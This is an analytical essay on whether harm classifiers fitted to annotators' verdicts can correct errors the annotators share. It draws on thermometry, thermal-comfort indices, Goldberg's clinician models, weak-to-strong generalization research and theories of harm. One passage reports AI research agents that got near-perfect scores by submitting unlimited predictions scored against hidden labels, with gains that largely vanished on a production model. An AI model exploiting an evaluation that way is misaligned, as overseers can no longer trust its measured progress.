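Suppose the prank has a badness of 6, and its raters are thinking of pranks, the worst of which has a badness of 8, so they give it 7.5. The war crime has a badness of 60, but its raters are thinking of atrocities, the worst of which has a badness of 100, so they give it 6. Everyone has applied the formula correctly, and everyone could agree that the war crime is ten times worse.

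Chituc and colleagues then used magnitude estimation, a method from research on the senses. People using it judge each thing relative to a stated benchmark. If the benchmark in this invented example has a badness of 3 and counts as 10 points, the prank gets 20 points and the war crime gets 200. In the real experiments, the absurd result disappeared. The method also led to roughly the opposite of what a recent study had concluded about moral luck, the question of whether people judge an act more harshly when chance makes its outcome worse.

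The error here is in the use of the scale. Researchers who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that people think the prank is worse. The prank ratings do not show that anyone was wrong about pranks or war crimes. Stanford University's *Vladimir Chituc*, a profile of the paper's first author, lists a similar result for anger. On ordinary labelled scales, women seemed to feel anger more intensely than men, but the difference disappeared on a scale designed for comparing groups.

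The result still resembles the two hands in that each group of raters judges an act relative to its own starting point. Researchers can fix this by giving all raters the same benchmark. In the experiments, the better evidence was another set of human judgments collected in a better way, so researchers did not have to use a derived measure to overrule the judgments it came from.

Such distortions matter for a harm classifier even if no one believes what the ratings imply, because a model trained on the first set of ratings could learn to score cruel pranks above war crimes. Ratings of online content may have a related problem. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* compared a labelled scale with questions that people could answer with any number. On the labelled scale, Americans' average rating for images of child exploitation was 1.88 times their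 average for the mildest harm. With free answers, the ratio was almost 15. The 1.88 means very little, because starting the scale one point lower would have changed it to about 2.5. The free answers at least let people express a large difference.

Researchers can also give raters several benchmarks, much as instrument makers used ice and steam. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, 151 students rated wrongness from 0 to 100 on a scale marked with examples from a national survey of crime severity. A noise disturbance was at 1, a fatal stabbing at 35 and a bomb that killed 20 people at 70. The examples help people use the numbers in the same way, but their values come from people's ratings, so they are not independent of human judgment as melting ice is. They also imply that killing 20 people with a bomb is only twice as bad as killing one with a knife, which conflicts with the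 judgment of anyone who finds that unbelievable.

Judging two acts in a different order can produce a closer parallel to the two hands. *Reluctance to Downplay* describes seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. People who judged the less serious wrong first condemned the worse one more strongly, while those who judged the worse one first often condemned both equally. In a poster, Geiser (2022) reports the same pattern in prison sentences, which were more similar when people considered the more serious crime first. A year in prison is the same length for everyone, so this pattern is harder to explain as a shift in what the labels mean.

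If there is one correct difference in seriousness between two crimes, at least one order must lead people to misstate it, but the conflict does not show which. People may also know that one crime is less serious but hesitate to say so because it could sound like an excuse. In that case, only what they say is mistaken. Someone could also deny that there is a single correct difference, though it is harder to deny that a bucket of water has a single correct temperature.

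So moral verdicts do conflict, but mostly over how bad things are relative to each other. These conflicts can justify adjusting a classifier's scores or rewording the questions put to annotators, but they don't help correct the judgment that a practice is harmless when nearly everyone gives that answer however researchers ask.

### Checked or fitted

The biggest difference between a thermometer and a harm classifier is how each came to agree with people. Mercury expands when heated whether or not anyone can feel the heat. People checked thermometers against their sensations and could have thrown the instrument away if the two had disagreed completely, but they could not have changed how mercury expands. Developers can change how a classifier responds, and they do so by training it to match human verdicts.

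This undermines the first step of Mckilliam's method. Agreement between mercury and touch is good evidence of a common cause, because it would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence. But training produces the agreement between a classifier and its annotators, so they would agree even if there were no such thing as harm. Michel points out in a note that agreement between two procedures is valuable partly because they may not share the same sources of error. A classifier fitted to annotators' verdicts can learn their errors too.

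Suppose developers had built a warmth classifier before anyone invented the thermometer. They trained it on thousands of descriptions of objects, such as "a steel block left outside overnight in winter", and reports of how warm each one felt. The classifier would score the steel block lower than a wooden block left beside it. It would do the same with new objects of steel and wood, give the same answer every time and match nearly everyone's judgment. But if its users took the score as a measure of temperature, they would make the same mistake as the people whose reports trained it. A mercury thermometer gives the same reading for both blocks because it wasn't fitted to reports of how warm things feel.

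The best reply is that a model fitted to human verdicts need not reproduce all of them. The model learns from the descriptions of the cases as well as the verdicts, and most verdicts about harm probably depend on real features of the cases, such as injury or fear. A model that captures the main pattern may disagree with the verdicts that do not fit it, and those may well be the mistaken ones. Similarly, engineers often trust a smooth curve drawn through scattered readings more than any single reading, even though the curve is based only on those readings.

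Fitting is also an accepted practice in measurement, and a rule against it would disqualify almost every instrument. The Florentine makers changed the bulb and tube of a thermometer until it read correctly, and laboratories still calibrate platinum thermometers at fixed points. Psychologists did a mild form of fitting when they kept the Binet scale because it agreed with teachers and dropped tests that did not.

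This reply shows that a classifier can correct some of the verdicts it learned from, but it works best for mistakes that fall in different directions, as scattered readings do. A mistake that most annotators make in the same direction is part of the main pattern, and the model will tend to learn it. The thermometer examples do not help here. Laboratories calibrate platinum at a few fixed points, and the metal's physical properties determine its behaviour between them, whereas a large model is flexible enough to fit almost any pattern in people's verdicts. The fixed points are also physical events, such as the melting of ice, rather than reports of how cold something feels.

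The primacy objection therefore fails as a general rule about measurement, because people can have good reason to trust a derived measure over some of the judgments it came from, as they do with thermometers. A narrower version of the objection still holds for fitted measures. A classifier's agreement with the verdicts used to train it is no evidence that it responds to anything beyond them, so its score alone cannot defeat a verdict that nearly all the annotators share. The score would need support from evidence that did not come from the labels. The clinic's missed appointments are evidence of this kind, because people judge that a missed appointment matters, but their judgment does not affect how many patients missed one.

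## Which human errors can a trained model remove, and which does it copy?

A model trained on many verdicts tends to lose the mistakes that differ between annotators and keep the ones they share, because averaging the verdicts tends to cancel only the mistakes that differ.

### The parts of a label

Suppose annotators rate how harmful an event is from 0 to 100, and suppose there is a correct answer. Each rating is then a sum:

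label = truth + shared error + independent error

Shared error is the part of judges' error that goes in the same direction for most of them, while independent error varies from judge to judge with no common direction.

Suppose the correct rating for the AI agent that moved a clinic's appointments to the early morning is 60, because many patients cannot travel at that hour. The annotators overlook this, so their ratings are 20 points too low on average. They also differ among themselves, with a standard deviation of 15 points. About two-thirds of single ratings will then fall between 25 and 55. The average of 25 ratings will usually fall between 37 and 43, and the average of 2,500 between 39.7 and 40.3. Independent error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, but the shared error stays at 20 points, so hiring more annotators brings the average closer to 40 instead of 60.

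If a model is trained on these ratings with a penalty on the squared distance between output and label, the output with the smallest total penalty is also the average label, 40. Cross-entropy loss has a similar effect for yes/no labels. If 80% of annotators call a harmful message harmless, the harm score with the lowest loss is 0.2, so a filter that blocks messages scoring above 0.5 will let it through.

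The model pools information from similar cases, so it can average out independent errors even when each case has only one label. Pooling also leads it to learn errors that annotators share. If annotators make the same mistake whenever a case has a certain feature, that feature helps to predict the label, and the model learns to use it.

Real labels are messier than this. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

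error = β + ρ + σ

β is error that comes from the case itself, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads even careful readers. ρ comes from an annotator's lasting tendency, such as misjudging medical claims for lack of training, and σ is momentary noise from tiredness or distraction. A dataset in which several people labelled the same pairs of sentences showed evidence of all three. More labels will remove σ, but they remove ρ only if the annotators' tendencies differ. Most of Delphi's annotators came from similar backgrounds, so some of their tendencies probably led to the same errors.

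Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks, such as detecting hate speech, in which the true label may differ between annotators. Some of the apparent error in the equation would then be legitimate disagreement.

### Voting for and against the truth

Majority votes follow the same pattern. Suppose five judges each get a yes/no case wrong 20% of the time, independently of each other. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

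10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

So the vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. Now suppose the case contains a harm that 80% of judges overlook. The same calculation with 0.8 and 0.2 exchanged gives a wrong majority 94.2% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse:

| Number of judges | Majority wrong if 20% of judges err | Majority wrong if 80% of judges err |
|---|---|---|
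| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

A vote amplifies the more common answer. A developer who sees only the votes can't tell which column a case belongs in, because 80% of the judges agree in both columns.

### When a classifier and a judge disagree

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of yes/no cases wrong and a human judge gets 20% wrong, with their errors again independent. In 1,000 cases, the judge alone is wrong in about 190 (0.95 × 0.20 × 1,000) and the classifier alone in about 40 (0.05 × 0.80 × 1,000). They disagree in about 230 cases, and the classifier is right in 190 of them, or 83%. Someone who knew these error rates would have good reason to side with the classifier, even if its developers had trained it on verdicts from judges no better than this one.

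The result depends on the two sets of mistakes being independent. Suppose another 100 cases contain the harm that 80% of judges overlook, and the classifier has learned to overlook it every time. The judge and the classifier will both miss the harm in about 80 of these cases, and only the judge will notice it in the other 20. A policy of trusting the classifier when they disagree would overrule the judge in those 20 cases.

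If every judge overlooks the harm, there are no disagreements to mark the 100 cases for review. The classifier would even get a perfect score on these cases if its developers tested it against the judges' labels. Sagredo had the same difficulty with his three thermoscopes, which all moved together when the air pressure changed.

### Models of clinicians

The best early evidence that a model can outperform the people it imitates comes from clinical psychology. Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) used data that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis and had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that yields a profile of scores. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate each patient from least to most psychotic using only these profiles.

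Goldberg then modelled each psychologist's ratings as a weighted sum of 11 scores, choosing the weights that best predicted those ratings. Only after choosing the weights did he use the diagnoses, to test the psychologists and the models. He calculated how strongly each set of ratings correlated with the diagnoses (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match).

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with diagnosis |
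|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the 29 psychologists' average rating | 0.33 |
| Average rating of the 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the person. Testing the models on the patients used to build them does not fully explain this result, because when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

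Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, illness and distraction make the same person rate the same profile differently at different times, but a formula always gives the same answer. The formula also loses something, because a psychologist may notice a meaningful combination of scores that a weighted sum cannot represent. Goldberg put the two effects into one equation:

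gain from modelling = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₛ is how well the model predicts the psychologist's own ratings, and Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the model's output and that best sum. C measures how much useful information the model leaves out. For the typical psychologist, Rₛ was 0.77, Rₑ 0.46, G 0.68 and C 0.08. The part before the minus sign, the gain from consistency, is about 0.07, and the part after it, the loss from ignoring combinations of scores, is about 0.05. The net gain is roughly the 0.03 in the table.

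Modelling did not improve the average judgment of all 29 psychologists; its score fell from 0.35 to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model had little left to remove.

The remaining error was mostly shared among the psychologists. The model of their average rating and the formula fitted to the diagnoses were both weighted sums of the same 11 scores, so the gap between 0.33 and 0.46 must come from the weights. As a group, the psychologists relied too much on some scores and too little on others, and the model copied this. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's 1965 warning that a model of judges with "common misconceptions" about the evidence will repeat them. Getting from 0.33 to 0.46 required the diagnoses, which provided evidence that the ratings did not contain.

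The typical gain was small, and in one of the seven patient groups the typical psychologist clearly beat the typical model, by 0.20 to 0.13. The diagnoses were also human judgments, though the people who made them presumably had more information than a questionnaire provides.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

Goldberg's formulas got all their information about psychosis from the psychologists' ratings. A modern harm classifier often starts as a language model pretrained on an enormous amount of text, so it might use facts that its annotators never considered.

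Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this idea at OpenAI, with a small model in place of fallible people. They trained the small model (the supervisor) on correct labels and had it label new cases, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger pretrained model (the student) on the supervisor's labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels, and called its accuracy the ceiling. They measured success as:

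gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the gap recovered is 0.5.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the task most like judging harm.

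Burns and colleagues also tested whether the type of mistake matters when the number of mistakes stays the same. For this they used simple models that answered science questions from a large model's internal data:

- In one version, they made the labels wrong at random. The student became much more accurate than its labels.
- In another, the supervisor used only part of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce all its mistakes. The student hardly improved on it.
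- In a third, they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the random mistakes.

The mixed version closely matches the error equation. Training removed the random part of the error and left the systematic part.

Imitation can also remove nearly all of the benefit. When Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, the average gap recovered was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original questions. The student could predict the labels by copying the supplied answer, and it did that instead of using its own knowledge of the subject.

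In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Expecting the same with human supervisors would be risky. Burns and colleagues point out that a pretrained model may have had little practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people do. Such a model could learn the verdicts people would give, including wrong ones.

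### Supervisors with systematic errors

By 2026 the best results were much higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents at Anthropic. On a dataset of chatbot replies ranked by preference, the researchers had recovered 0.23 of the gap after a week of adjusting earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions without limit and get back a score calculated from those labels. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the method added only half a point, which could have been chance.

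The agents' success shows how much a student can improve when there is a reliable measure of its progress. The developers of a harm classifier would usually have only more verdicts from people to measure it against.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes mathematically what happens when a weak model that makes systematic errors supervises a stronger "student" model. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak model may rely on the background and misclassify a cow in a desert. If such unusual pictures are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the pictures it labels for the student, the student will outperform the supervisor once there are enough labels. If they are not equally common, the student may fail to do so even with unlimited labels. The student's advantage tends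 to shrink with the square of the difference between the two proportions.

In experiments with image datasets, retraining the student on only the cases where it was most confident often repaired the damage. But the mathematical model assumes that the supervisor learned from labels that were correct apart from random noise, so its mistakes came from having too few examples, not from bad ones. Labels from annotators who all overlook the same harm are a worse starting point.

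A student can even end up worse than its supervisors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that this often happens when the new cases differ from those the supervisors learned from. Its method uses several supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. This beat other methods by over 30% on unfamiliar cases, but no choice of weights can remove a mistake that all the supervisors make. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a model's internal activity to estimate which labels to trust. It notes that students of weak supervisors still generally do worse than models trained on correct labels.

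### How a model could depart from a shared error

A model might still contradict a mistake that all its annotators make, if the mistake is inconsistent with their other verdicts. Suppose the training data include 1,000 decisions that caused patients to lose medical care. The annotators label 980 of them harmful but miss the harm in the other 20, which were decisions to move appointments to times when the patients could not travel. A simple model that treats all 1,000 alike will give each a harm score of 0.98, contradicting the 20 mistaken labels.

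This works only if the mistake is rare and the model can't easily distinguish the mislabeled cases from the others. If the annotators had missed the harm in 600 of the 1,000 cases, the simple model would score all 1,000 at 0.4 and call them harmless. A more flexible model could learn to treat rescheduling as a separate category and give even the original 20 cases a score near zero.

The same process can remove correct exceptions. Suppose the data include 980 descriptions of people cut with knives in fights, which annotators label harmful, and 20 of successful operations, which they label harmless. A model that cannot tell surgery from a knife fight will score both kinds of description 0.98. The numbers and the model's behaviour are the same as in the clinic example, but here the annotators were right.

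Pretraining is the other possible source of a correction. Pretraining text may include medical studies, accident reports and first-hand accounts of how people were hurt. A model could therefore connect early appointments with missed treatment even if none of its annotators did.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows that a pretrained model can be more accurate than human labels. The researchers chose a task at which such models are far better than people, and used a method that needs no human labels. The method searches for a consistent set of answers in which each helps the model predict the others. The model was right 80% of the time, as often as with correct labels, while human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so their consistency did not show that they were accurate. The model used less of its knowledge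 when it was shown the human labels as examples than when it was shown none.

The method fails when nothing in the model's pretraining would suggest the intended idea. For example, the researchers also tested it on pairs of poems, defining the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, and the model did no better than chance.

The clearest evidence of how much pretraining matters comes from *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Yao, Wang and colleagues took 154 saved versions of one language model and 317 of another, from the beginning of pretraining to the end. They trained each version on a smaller model's labels for which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. Versions with little pretraining did worse than the smaller model. With more pretraining they overtook it, but then their accuracy levelled off.

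In their mathematical model, the levelling off comes partly from the supervisor's systematic error. If φ is the largest amount by which this error can distort each training step, and μ is the strength of the pull towards the correct answer, the limit on the student's final squared error contains the term:

2φ² / μ²

More labels do not make this term smaller. Halving the supervisor's systematic error would cut it to a quarter.

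These experiments used preference labels from existing datasets as the correct answers. When a student outperformed its supervisor on harmlessness, it matched those labels more closely than the supervisor did. The experiments could not show whether the student was also more accurate about harm in cases where the labels were wrong.

Methods that draw on a model's pretraining knowledge can also draw out the wrong knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on data that contain a distracting feature. In one test, the model had to judge whether online comments had a certain feature, such as sexual explicitness, while the comments also varied in toxicity. Most methods picked up toxicity, whichever feature the researchers had asked about. With political statements, most picked up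 whether a statement leaned left or right instead of whether it was true. No method was reliable. A developer trying to draw out a model's knowledge of what hurts people might similarly get its knowledge of what people call harmful, which pretraining text also describes at length.

Much of the text used in pretraining comes from people who share the annotators' blind spots. Suppose the correct rating is 60, the annotators' average is 40, and pretraining alone would lead the model to 45. Any weighted average of the two falls between 40 and 45, short of the correct rating. If pretraining instead led the model to 80, an equal mixture would give 60, but nobody could know that equal weights were right without knowing the answer. For a more general case, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) concludes that if the pretrained model and the supervisor's labels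 are both biased, combining them will generally not lead to the truth, however much data there is.

A student therefore gains most from pretraining when its mistakes differ from its supervisor's. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirmed this with 12 pairs of models. They started from an existing measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap:

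k = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will overlap on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually overlap on 94%, k is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, so they are getting many of the same questions wrong. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for the models' confidence and which wrong answers they choose. They found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, which makes it riskier to use one model to check another.

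### Why the labels cannot show an improvement

Calculating k requires the correct answers, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often each model is right. Without them, perfect agreement between two models or two annotators could mean that both are right or that both make the same mistakes. Judging whether a classifier improves on its annotators when it disagrees with them also requires the correct answers.

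Suppose the annotators' average rating of the clinic's new schedule is 40, and a classifier rates it 60. At least two explanations fit:

| | Truth | Shared error | Average label | Classifier's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators are right | 40 | 0 | 40 | +20 |
| The annotators overlook a harm | 60 | −20 | 40 | 0 |

Each annotator's rating is the same in both situations, so the differences between annotators are also the same. A better analysis of the ratings could reveal which annotators are careless or unusually harsh, but not whether the whole group's ratings are 20 points too low.

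Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general form of this for students that learn from several supervisors. Adding any amount to the truth and subtracting the same amount from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. Disagreements between supervisors therefore show how their errors differ, but not what the errors have in common. The proof covers a simple class of students, whose output is a weighted combination of the labels, but the labels would be unchanged for any student.

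In one of their examples, two possible sets of correct answers are compatible with the same supervisors, labels and student. If the first set is correct, training a student on one supervisor's labels raises the average squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. If the second is correct, the same training lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25. Even with unlimited unlabelled cases and any number of trained students, a developer could not tell whether training had helped.

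Li and Cai show that a limited number of trustworthy labels, which they call anchors, can supply the missing information. To choose the best mixture of *m* supervisors, a developer needs to estimate at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student model is. Anchors may contain random noise that averages out to zero, but not the error that the supervisors share. Asking the same annotators to look at the clinic's schedule again would therefore not provide an anchor.

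## Is harm more like temperature or like thermal comfort?

If an office thermometer reads 21°C, it can show that someone who guesses 26°C is wrong, but not that someone who finds the room uncomfortable is wrong. Comfort is a response-dependent property, which means that it consists in how suitable observers respond. If harm is also response-dependent, a harm classifier can predict people's verdicts but can never show that a verdict they all share is wrong.

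### An index fitted to votes

The index engineers use most widely to predict thermal comfort is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer Ole Fanger derived from experiments in climate chambers. The 1,396 participants, mostly of college age, voted on how warm or cold they felt, using a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot).

ESRU's *Thermal comfort models* explains that the index combines physics with a curve fitted to these votes. The physics gives the thermal load on the body, *L*, which is the heat the body produces minus the heat it loses:

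L = H − E − B − R − C

H is the heat produced, and the other terms are the losses through evaporation from the skin, breathing, radiation and convection. The calculation assumes the skin temperature and sweating of a comfortable person. If *L* is zero, the index is zero too. But physics can't show how warm a given load feels, so Fanger used the average votes to convert the load into a point on the scale:

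PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

M is the rate at which the body produces heat, in watts per square metre of skin. A load of 20 watts per square metre gives a PMV of about 1, or "slightly warm", for someone at a desk (M = 70), but only about 0.65 for someone walking around (M = 116).

The index does poorly in real buildings. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared its predictions with 56,771 votes from field studies around the world. The index predicted the right point on the scale 34% of the time. Since about 41% of the votes were "neutral", predicting "neutral" every time would have been right more often. When the index predicted "cold", it was right 7% of the time, half as often as a random guess.

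Fanger designed the index to predict a group's average vote, so individual votes are a harsh test. But the averages did not match either:

average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

When the index predicted "warm" (+2), the average vote was therefore only about +1, "slightly warm". When it predicted "neutral", about a quarter of the occupants found the conditions unacceptable, compared with an expected 5%. In a Chinese database of 41,977 records, the index was right 41.2% of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% of the time in buildings without heating or cooling running (Du, Lian and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models*).

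Cheung and colleagues blamed the model, and none of these researchers concluded that the occupants were wrong about how they felt. *Prediction of thermal sensation in non-air-conditioned buildings in warm climates* (2002) had already proposed multiplying the index by an "expectancy factor", because people who expect heat seem to find it less severe. According to Du and colleagues, revisions of this type improve accuracy by no more than 5%. The international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), still uses the index, but ISO draft guidance also describes a version that adjusts to occupants' feedback. So researchers change the comfort index when it disagrees with occupants' votes, whereas people trust a thermometer over their own hand when judging temperature.

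Building engineers likewise accommodate individual differences in comfort instead of treating them as errors to correct. The American standard, ASHRAE's *Thermal Environmental Conditions for Human Occupancy* (2023), aims for conditions that satisfy a majority of occupants. An addendum that ASHRAE (2026) approved in August suggests asking people whether they usually feel colder or hotter than others do. The answers can help a building manager decide where people should sit or who needs their own heating or cooling.

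Many people who vote "slightly warm" or "slightly cool" want a change, although researchers commonly assume they are content. In *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) found that 68% of those who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer. They recommend asking people directly whether they want a change. The evidence against the assumption came from the same people's answers to another question, so occupants remained the authority on their own comfort.

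The people in a room are not the authority on whether it is safe. ASHRAE's standard prohibits using it to override safety or health requirements. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and a room with a lethal amount of it can feel comfortable to the people inside. Harm therefore can't be exactly like comfort, because everyone in a room can be in danger without knowing it.

### Measuring the senses themselves

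Even a response can be hard to measure, and people can be wrong about some of their own responses. Barwich and Chang (2015), in *Sensory Measurements*, argue that measuring the senses raises the same problems as measuring temperature, although in sensory measurement a person is both the object of study and the instrument. One is coordination, or connecting a concept to something observable, as thermometer makers had to connect temperature to the height of mercury. The other is standardization, or making the results of different tests and observers comparable.

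Their main example is smell. Doctors want to measure it because people often begin to lose it early in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease. A test from the University of Pennsylvania has 40 patches to scratch and sniff, and combines different abilities into one score. A European kit called Sniffin' Sticks uses scented felt pens and tests three abilities separately: detecting a faint odour, telling odours apart and naming them. Some patients who have had part of the brain removed are bad at naming odours but detect faint ones normally. A single score could hide this difference, and it is not obvious that "sense of smell" is a single thing that can be measured.

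Another test measures how people's sniffing changes when they are exposed to an odour, especially a foul one. If someone does not recognize an odour on the Pennsylvania test but sniffs differently when it is present, their nose is probably detecting it. Doctors then have reason to reject the conclusion that the person cannot smell it and to look for a problem elsewhere.

Barwich and Chang think researchers can make progress on standardization by starting with several plausible tests, keeping those that roughly agree, and using them for further research that may correct them. This is how the rival methods displaced Wedgwood's clay. They quote the philosopher Eran Tal, who doubts that the process would work for questionnaires about well-being, and reply that physicists also had to start without knowing what their instruments measured.

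But in a smell test, the tester knows which odour is on each patch. Physicists had no such answer key, and comfort surveys have none either, because nobody has a list of which rooms are really comfortable. So the success of smell tests is reason for optimism about harm only where verdicts are more like naming an odour, which a person can get wrong, than like finding it pleasant.

### What a verdict of harm claims

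In an influential 1984 account, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harming someone as setting back their interests, meaning the things in which they have a stake, such as health, money, reputation and freedom. For criminal law, he added that the setback must also wrong the person by violating their rights. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a better shop suffers a setback, but the better shop has not violated the shopkeeper's rights.

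A rival account compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise:

harm = W(without the event) − W(with the event)

W is how well the person's life goes. Suppose an AI agent moves a patient's appointment, and the patient misses treatment as a result. If W is 55 but would have been 70 had the agent left the appointment alone, the harm is 15. If a strike would have closed the clinic on the original day and W would have been 55 anyway, the harm is zero. The numbers are invented, but the formula shows what evidence to look for, such as how similar patients fared when nobody moved their appointments.

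The comparison gives odd results in some cases. If a second agent would have moved the same appointment a minute later, the first agent counts as having done no harm, though it seems responsible for the missed treatment. A person who decides not to give a friend £1,000 leaves the friend worse off than if they had given it, but few people would call that harming the friend. Feinberg's account avoids the second result if a setback means a fall from where the friend already was. Medical and financial records can't show which account is right, because both accounts are compatible with the same records. Annotators who rely on different accounts will give conflicting labels even when they agree on every event.

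On either account, a judgment of harm combines an empirical claim with an evaluative one. "Moving the appointments was harmful" implies that the move caused certain effects, such as missed treatment, and that those effects were bad for the patients. Almost nobody would dispute the second claim, so hospital records could nearly settle the question. In other cases, people disagree about the evaluation. Suppose a strict upbringing leaves someone contented but unable to imagine living any other way. Two people could know everything about that person's life and still disagree about whether the upbringing did harm.

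Calling an act cruel adds a claim about motive. A dentist and a torturer may cause the same amount of pain, but the torturer wants the victim to suffer. Calling it wrong adds something else again, as these cases show:

| Act | Injury? | Cruel? | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes a diseased leg with the patient's consent | Yes | No | No |
| A driver who is texting hits a pedestrian | Yes | No | Yes |
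| A kidnapper torments a captive for fun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A poisoner's plan fails and the target never finds out | No | Depends on the motive | Yes |

Evidence that an act caused no injury would refute the claim that it injured someone, but not the claim that it was wrong. If annotators use the single label "harmful" for all three columns, developers can't tell which claim a measurement of injury would test.

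### Could fully informed people all be wrong?

A whole group can be wrong about the empirical part of a verdict, for example because nobody has checked what happened to the patients. Philosophers disagree about whether people who knew all such facts and had thought carefully could still be wrong about the evaluative part. Their theories mostly concern right and wrong, but one can take similar positions on what is bad for a person.

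Cornell realists such as Boyd and Sturgeon think such people could be wrong, as does Peter Railton, who holds a closely related view. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton holds that moral inquiry is continuous with empirical inquiry and that present moralities could be mistaken "in quite general ways". He also describes moral properties as objective but relational. Being poisonous is one such property. A mushroom is poisonous only in relation to some organism, but a village cannot make it safe by agreeing that it is. Realism explains well how a society could discover that something it had approved of was doing terrible damage. It allows a measure to reveal an annotator's slip, to support either side when one annotator disagrees with the pool, and to count against a verdict that the whole pool holds on reflection.

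*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses a difficulty that the philosopher Sharon Street raised for Boyd in 2006. Another community might use its word "good" for a different property, and no standard independent of both communities' attitudes would show whose use was right. The *Comments* endorse the reply that each community could still be stating truths that do not depend on its beliefs. The reply is sound, but it implies that if two pools of annotators used "harm" for different properties, a disagreement between them would not show that either had made a mistake, though either could still be wrong about its own property.

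In the 1980s, John McDowell and David Wiggins compared values to colours to explain how values can be real and still depend on human feeling. Something is red, roughly, if it looks red to normal people in normal light, but redness is still a real feature of tomatoes. Values differ from colours, on their view, because something is bad if it merits a certain response, not just if it causes one. A spider can frighten a whole family without being dangerous. An annotator can therefore be wrong through carelessness, and so can a majority that is poorly informed or insensitive. But we can only tell which responses are merited by using other human evaluations. A measurement could therefore show that people had missed a fact, but not that well-informed and sensitive people had responded wrongly to it. This still leaves more room for correction than thermal comfort does, because a person who feels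 uncomfortable is uncomfortable whether or not the conditions merit it.

Constructivists hold that moral truths result from a procedure or follow from a point of view. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In Street's, what a person has reason to value depends on what follows from the values they already have. Constructivism is attractive because it bases morality's authority on the people it binds, without any further moral facts. A whole group can still be wrong, just as an entire class can make the same mistake in arithmetic. But if the group has carried out the procedure correctly with all the relevant facts, no measurement can count against the result. Street's version also weakens the case for letting the majority overrule one annotator, because that annotator's different verdict may follow correctly from different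 values.

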